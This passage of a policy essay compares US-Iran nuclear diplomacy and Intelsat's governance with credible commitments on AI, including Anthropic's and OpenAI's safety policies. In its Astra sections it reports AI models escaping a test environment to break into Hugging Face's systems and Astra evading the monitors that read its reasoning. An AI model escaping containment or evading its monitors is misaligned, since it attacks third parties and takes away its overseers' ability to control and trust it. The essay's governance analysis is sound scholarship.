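In late September American envoys and Araghchi exchanged messages through mediators at the UN General Assembly, the first such contact since July, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). At the end of October Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, that talks to prevent possible American attacks would have to deal with the nuclear question, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*. Talks through Qatar then ended without a breakthrough (The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*).

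Media reports in early November described a plan from Qatar and Pakistan to limit Iranian enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the same limit as in the 2015 deal. Baghaei denied that the two sides were discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Press reports during the year also described a proposed 20-year suspension of enrichment. That would be stricter than the 2015 deal and would last five years longer than its main limits, but it would still have an end date, which would revive the old argument about what happens afterwards. This time, Iran would also be starting with a stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium that inspectors could not locate.

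The United States has also demanded written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to an unnamed source quoted by Al Arabiya (Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*). Araghchi has said Iran is willing to negotiate about its uranium enriched to 60 per cent but will not send it abroad (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*). Rezaei's council has taken the same position (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

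Araghchi complains that American promises do not last. According to the Hindustan Times, he asked why Iran should sign a deal that might be broken within a couple of months, and noted that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June memorandum. In the talks of 2021 and 2022, Iran had similarly wanted assurance that a later US president would not leave a revived deal. The Biden administration could not give it because a president cannot bind the next one by a political agreement.

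Written guarantees would not solve the problem for either side. The 2015 deal was already written in great detail, and the Security Council had endorsed it. Smaller exchanges might work better. For example, Iran could dilute a fixed amount of uranium under inspection each month in return for access to a fixed amount of its frozen money. Either side could then stop after losing one instalment if the other failed to deliver. Inspectors would have to return to the sites, and both sides would have to accept a baseline. Iran could still resume enrichment after receiving the last payment.

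The United States and Iran currently cannot agree on who should move first. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said in November that there would be no talks until the United States met seven conditions, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). The conditions include lifting the blockade, easing sanctions and releasing frozen assets. Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates on 3 December to coordinate messages to Tehran. An American official told Axios that no serious talks were under way and that Washington would not make concessions just to start talks, according to Lebanon24 (2026). Trump has said that he will not decide his next steps before the new year.

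On 5 December Araghchi described the June memorandum as an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed, with five or six ships a day passing through, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war.

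## Intelsat, and promises by a country that leads in a technology

Iran doubts that the United States will keep a deal once it no longer needs one. The same doubt arises when one country is so far ahead in a technology that it could manage without the others. In the early 1960s, only the United States could build a satellite network covering the world. It invited other countries to own the network jointly, on terms that gave it control at first but required it to renegotiate within a few years. When it did, it gave up its majority.

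### The interim agreement of 1964

The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and in May 1961 he announced plans for a moon landing and a global satellite system. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT 1978).

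Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the US government's motives for creating Intelsat. Officials expected that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build its own network, mainly for the busy routes between the United States and Europe. They wanted a network that also reached developing countries, where the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

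The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. It gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore not fall below 0.83 × 61.0, or about 50.6 per cent.

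The United States had 61% of the votes, so the other members could never outvote it, and it could carry an ordinary vote alone if enough of them attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches, needed another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points together, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members had not settled certain matters needed for the first global network after 60 days, 8.5 extra points were enough, and the United States could go ahead without Europe if those three countries agreed.

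The members' committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. Because the process began on a fixed date, nobody had to certify that a condition had been met, but the parties were only obliged to negotiate. The interim terms remained in force until permanent ones replaced them, which favoured the United States. The agreement guaranteed the other members only an opportunity to contribute to general policy, not more votes, and the committee was to consider making the interim arrangements permanent.

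### The permanent agreement of 1971

The conference opened on time in February 1969, but governments needed more than two years and a compromise proposal from Australia and Japan to agree on a text. The agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and created the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, in its permanent form. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). The table compares the two agreements.

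| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0 per cent at first, never below about 50.6 | At most 40 per cent |
| Votes needed for a major decision | The American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Manager of the network | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own director general |
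| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The limit of 40 per cent applied however much the United States used the network. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But a proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they held, so the United States needed three allies on the board to be sure of blocking a proposal.

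According to Forethought, the United States agreed to renegotiate because its negotiators wanted control during the first few years, when the members would choose the type of satellite, and expected to make promises about later years in exchange. They got the satellites they wanted, which stay above one point on the equator and work with cheaper ground stations. They were also in a hurry, because new transatlantic cables might have taken the network's customers. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would let Europe bargain harder in the renegotiation, so the Americans tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

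In 1964 the United States was in the opposite position to the rising power in Fearon's model. Its partners could believe its promise to renegotiate because they expected to be stronger when the time came.

This explains why the United States made the promise better than it explains why it kept it. In 1971 Europe was still eight years from having its own rocket for launching satellites. The interim agreement let members use jointly funded inventions without paying royalties, except those related to launching. The United States could also have kept its majority by blocking the permanent agreement, which needed approval from members holding two-thirds of the votes under the interim one.

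The United States had more to lose from such a refusal than it does at Guantánamo Bay. Any member could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice. A satellite network also needs ground stations at both ends, so foreign governments had to build them or let Americans build them. An international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies, which further constrained the United States. By 1969 the network reached every continent, and the members had made the early decisions that mattered most to the United States. By then, the willing participation of its partners was probably worth more to the United States than a majority.

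The United States could have regained its majority only by persuading the other members to amend the treaty. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and optical cables had taken much of its business.

### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

MacAskill and Hadshar wrote their history to support their proposal to use Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Other writers have usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think AGI, like satellite communications, would have mainly commercial uses but also matter a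 great deal to governments.

MacAskill and Hadshar think any workable project has to appeal to the United States, and Intelsat did so through weighted voting that still left American allies some influence. It was also quick to set up. Governments signed the interim agreement two years after Congress passed the Comsat law, partly because only a small group negotiated it and partly because they left the hardest questions for later. Officials used the project to choose which kind of satellite the world would get. Members of an AI project could similarly pay for safe and useful applications and prohibit dangerous ones. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international AI project is desirable overall, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two.

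MacAskill and Hadshar also discuss several ways in which AI differs from satellites. AGI would be worth far more and have more important military uses, so the United States might be less willing to share it. They suggest giving only a few founding members full access to the technology. Governments have also played a smaller part in developing AI than in developing satellites. The United States relies more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which MacAskill and Hadshar think could help. Taiwan's TSMC makes advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce them.

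Two other differences weaken the comparison more than MacAskill and Hadshar allow. First, the United States wanted foreign users, because international calls need someone at the other end and because it aimed to win over developing countries. An AI developer may want foreign customers too, but its system would work without them. Second, as they note, US dependence on TSMC and ASML could end if the country built its own chip industry or came to own enough chips. If its allies accepted an interim agreement while it still needed them, they might have less to offer when they renegotiated, and would then be relying on a promise from a rising power.

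Second, the United States could not coerce other countries with its lead in satellites. It could deny them a place in the network, but it could not use communications satellites to disarm them. A large lead in AI might give a country that power. In an interview with Forethought, Hadshar discusses whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. Her paper with MacAskill leaves open whether the members of a joint project could enforce its rules against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

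MacAskill later wrote a fuller proposal, with draft treaty text, that relies heavily on the Intelsat model. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's drafters never had to deal with that risk of dictatorship. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) describes the work as unfinished and says he does not plan to continue it.

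### Could a leader in AI promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the harder case, in which a lead in AI does bring the power to coerce. In their scenario, the United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible. But a rival that feared this outcome might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, to avoid losing its independence. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could prevent such a war by promising never to threaten its rivals' survival.

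American companies lead in AI, but Patell and Guest focus on the government because it could buy or take control of what the companies build. Rivals may also assume that the companies and the government work together. Some Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI would worsen the basic commitment problem that a promise of restraint faces. In the power-shift problem, the promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger. A penalty or a sum of money that would deter it today may then seem trivial, especially if AI has also made it much richer. In the type-shift problem, the government itself changes. Voters may replace its leaders, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination looks possible. Even a rival that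 knew exactly what the United States intends today would not know what it will want later.

The two authors set out a simple model. The leading state, which is either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. War costs each side c. If the rival waits, the leader obtains its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth V to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. If breaking the promise costs the leader m, an aggressive leader keeps it only if

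m ≥ V.

If V is 100, for example, a penalty of 30 still leaves the leader 70 better off for breaking its promise.

This condition applies only to costs that depend on what the leading country does. The paper uses a standard classification of costly signals, which are actions that make a promise more believable because they carry a cost.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
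|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | None | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Money held by a third party |

Sunk and installment costs work badly here. Suppose the leader spends 30 at the start, whatever it does afterwards. An aggressive leader ends up with 70 if it uses its advantage and loses 30 if it does not, so it is still 100 better off using it. The spending does not reveal the leader's intentions either. A restrained leader would spend up to c to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would spend up to c + V, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader can therefore match whatever a restrained one is willing to spend.

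Tying hands can work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise is usually a loss of reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other states normally punish a cheat in later dealings, which a dominant power might no longer need. Reducible costs are more promising because the leading country has something concrete to lose, although the loss would still have to exceed V.

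### Removing the option

The United States could try to make domination impossible rather than just less worthwhile, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask. Rivals who were sure the systems had these limits would be completely reassured.

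Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, however, and users regularly find ways around the restrictions. A rival would need to check the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A permitted system could still do ordinary scientific work that led to a weapon, or help build a successor without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider having each generation of AI pass the guarantee on to the next, but warn that this could make mistakes in an AI system's goals much harder to correct.

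They also suggest milder steps that need no technical breakthrough. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording of such a requirement would matter, because one earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an attack by automated systems might meet neither condition. Some of these steps could also backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close.

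### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest then describe three speculative mechanisms, all well beyond what the United States would accept today.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its promise. The third party would act as certifier, so both sides would have to trust its judgement. The arrangement would also need a rule for returning the assets. If they came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until after that date to break the promise. One answer is to keep AI chips permanently in another country and let Americans use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. Chips that need another party's key to run would give that party similar power without having to be moved. Another answer is to return the assets only long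 after American AI reached a stated level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

The assets would have to remain valuable even to a country that AI had made extremely rich, so the amount in escrow might have to grow with the economy. The third party would also have to be able to stop the United States from seizing the assets. Russia took over the port it was renting at Sevastopol, and a country with a decisive advantage might recover its chips just as easily. Patell and Guest suggest that the third party could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, which would force the United States to strike two targets at once.

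Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Each weapon would stay locked unless its own sensors and software detected an attack. Rivals would be reassured only if they could confirm that the lock was real, that the United States could not remove it and that it was not building unrestricted replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since a few would offer little reassurance if most other weapons were unrestricted.

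The hardest requirement is that neither side be able to fool the sensors. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction might be more robust, such as making a missile disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The missile would need to detect only its own location. But it could not be used to retaliate unless its owner could lift the restriction after being attacked, which would again raise the question of who decides whether an attack has happened.

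Under automatic degradation, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for instance by cutting off power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the snapback clause in the Iran deal. A working mechanism would be more automatic, because snapback still depended on governments to enforce the sanctions. It would also be more dangerous if it went wrong, because an enemy could fake evidence of a first strike and disable American defences just before attacking.

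The designers would therefore have to decide how long the damage should last and whether anyone could stop the process. An override would protect against false alarms, but a dominant United States might abuse it. The mechanism would also have to cover new AI systems and weapons, or the United States could build replacements outside it. Patell and Guest suggest that an attempt to build replacements could trigger the mechanism, although somebody would first have to detect the attempt.

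### When restraint might be believable

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to promise restraint credibly if rivals were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use that advantage against them. Even then, they think a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might make the promise credible. They consider a credible promise more feasible when rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it or whether the United States would use it.

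Their model illustrates how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It will wait if it puts the risk of domination below 20 per cent. If it sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it, the total risk is 28 per cent, and the rival attacks. American promises need only reduce the last figure to 30 per cent to lower the total to about 17 per cent and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the promises would have to reduce the last figure below 20 per cent.

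A promise also doesn't need to stay reliable for as long if rivals expect the American lead to be temporary. They can accept a promise that seems reliable for five years if they expect to catch up in four. Intelsat's members were in a similar position in 1964, when they accepted American control because they expected to have more bargaining power later.

This favourable situation may not last. If American AI kept pulling ahead, rivals would become surer that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and less hopeful of catching up, so promises that once satisfied them would no longer be enough. The United States would then have to offer more while needing its rivals' cooperation less. Patell and Guest therefore present restraint as one option to weigh against others, such as deliberately keeping countries' AI capabilities in balance or not building superintelligence at all.

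## AI companies' conditional promises

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could credibly promise if it came to dominate AI. AI companies have been making promises about their systems since 2023, and events have tested several of them. In most cases, the company itself judges whether the condition in its promise holds, and it can also rewrite the promise.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a pledge to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. As Karnofsky (2024) describes it, a company must have specific safeguards in place for a model with a given capability, and will delay the model if necessary until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that customers could not get that help from it.

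Karnofsky's longer paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains the political appeal of these promises. People who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. A company also gives up little when it signs. It has to act on the promise later, when the system is most valuable and rivals are probably close behind, so the temptation to break the promise is greatest when it takes effect.

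Sixteen companies made a joint conditional pledge at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, and more joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had defined as intolerable. Each company chose its own level and tests.

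The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor. Slow progress on an earlier promise supported his view. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

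### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

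Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. When test results were unclear, Anthropic tended to assume the worse case. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the next level of protection. Eight days before it had to meet the security standard for that level, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered insiders with sophisticated means, though the narrower version may have been more realistic.

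Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic turned many of its old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. For itself, it promised a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

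Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and a single company could not meet some of the planned security requirements without government help. Its main argument was that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, worked on the revision and defended it.

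Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, told Time he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm because there is no fixed threshold for stopping. The new condition is also least likely to apply in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. No company would then have a significant lead, so none would have to wait.

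The effect of one company's pause depends on the source of the danger. Suppose four companies each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 7.8 per cent, and if one company stops, it falls to 5.9 per cent, a worthwhile reduction even though the others continue. But if the main danger is that criminals will get a particular capability from whichever company offers it, one company's pause does little. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for such misuse than for accidents with its own systems.

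Anthropic has issued four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 3.0, the first in April and the latest on 8 July, according to the changelog in the July edition (2026). Outsiders can at least follow the changes, because Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online, most with the amendments marked.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy retained a promise to halt, and in 2026 one of its models reached the level at which it applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model at the Critical level opens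 up a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI says it will then "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

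The framework contains no such standard. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for the High level, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay criticizing the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities and said the framework was not much of a commitment.

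A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. The same people approve changes to the framework. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. If none of these people finds that a model has crossed a threshold, development continues.

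OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the provision as a response to a changing field, while Fortune (2025) reports that it drew criticism.

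The provision resembles the naval escalator clauses, except that OpenAI has no treaty partners to notify or consult. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet this requirement. The real limit is therefore the test of overall risk, which OpenAI applies to itself. The company did not invoke the provision when it announced its decisions on Astra.

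### Two disputes before Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. The framework requires them for High cyber models in large-scale internal use, and mentions the condition about long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring description of the risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the documents were not ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's reading was possible, but a policy is a weak restraint on a company that can interpret it after the fact.

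In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin and others told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, but noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" made this debatable because it was unclear how severe the exploited flaws had been. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It later said that Astra, which had no part in the attack, was the first model it had classified as Critical, so it evidently did not accept the critics' view.

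### The Astra decision

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

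Eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

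OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was Critical. In tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

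| | Written requirement or expectation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Decide whether the model is Critical | Could not rule it out on 7 August; confirmed it on 1 September |
| Development | Halt until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard | Paused work below its new controls, delayed its largest run and continued other training |
| Framework | Expected to update it before any model became Critical | Announced a revision in August but applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra |
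| Release | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Judged its own safeguards sufficient and began the release on 3 September |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what it had to do before development could continue. A reader who took "halt further development" literally would have expected all work on Astra to stop by 7 August, if the promise covered models that might be Critical. The text allows OpenAI to reply that it had made no firm finding by then, and that work could continue wherever it had specified and applied stricter controls. But OpenAI also wrote those controls and decided that they were good enough, with no published Critical standard against which outsiders could check its decision.

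Even the two-week pause may not show that the promise worked. *Path to Astra* links the pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might have paused without any Critical threshold. The framework more clearly influenced the delays after 7 August, because the company tied its strictest security controls to the possible Critical finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

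OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. It warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

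OpenAI had evidence for its confidence. In a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack and run without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the systems that read its reasoning when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

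OpenAI can still narrow or withdraw access to Astra, because customers use it on servers that the company or its partners control. It would lose that option if it published the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) or if someone stole them. Withdrawing access also would not erase users' knowledge of security flaws they have already found with the model's help.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the declaration of AGI

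Microsoft and OpenAI put a conditional promise into a commercial contract. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology short of AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board, which then belonged to a charity, would decide when the company had built AGI. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the charity's control.

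The board's power to declare AGI also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and built products on OpenAI's models, and a declaration could cut it off from their successors. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had been reached. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a further test, which defined AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. That test was easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, but it measured commercial success, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

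On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies did not publish the panel's membership or its test. They also reduced the effect of a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

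If the panel never agreed, Microsoft would still lose the research rights in 2030. Similarly, Iran would have received its later sanctions relief on a fixed date even if inspectors had never reached their Broader Conclusion. The announced terms set no end date for the revenue payments, so a deadlock would have favoured Microsoft by letting the payments continue.

In April 2026 the companies replaced that trigger with a date. Under the amended terms, OpenAI pays the revenue share until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through other cloud companies. The announcement gave the expert panel no role. Five months later OpenAI welcomed its customers to "the AGI era", but this did not affect the payments or the licence. Neither company can change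 the contract without the other's consent, whereas OpenAI can change its Preparedness Framework on its own.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei also called for AI companies to coordinate with one another on the pace of development, and for governments to do so too.

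An evaluator inside the company could correct the developer's conflict of interest. Suppose that releasing a model now would earn its developer 10 and cause expected harm of 15, of which the developer would bear only 3. The developer would gain 7 by releasing it, although everyone together would lose 5. An evaluator whose income does not depend on the release has less reason to overlook the 12 that falls on others. Working inside the company also matters because some of the danger arises before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a reviewer who saw only finished products would have seen them too late.

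To act as a certifier, the evaluator would need to see unreleased models, training plans and security incidents, and to publish its conclusions without the company's permission. The company would also have to accept a consequence in advance, such as stopping training above a stated capability unless the evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. In the Iran deal, the inspectors' report triggered sanctions relief under rules that Iran could not rewrite alone. A company that has only volunteered to admit evaluators could dismiss them, narrow their access or overrule them. Evaluators who expect this may also soften their findings to stay.

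A reasonable objection to giving evaluators a veto is that tests of dangerous capabilities are still imprecise, as Anthropic found, so a cautious evaluator could delay a useful system on weak evidence. A limited veto would reduce that harm. For instance, an adverse finding could stop a training run for 30 days, after which the company would need a second opinion from a body it had not chosen.

President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

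The external auditor is the most useful of these measures, since OpenAI already has internal controls and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, but in August 2026 the hardest question was what OpenAI's policy required. An auditor who accepted the company's interpretation would have found little wrong. An audit also helps less if the company can amend the policy first. Because the accord has no legal force, a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure, but no penalty under the accord.

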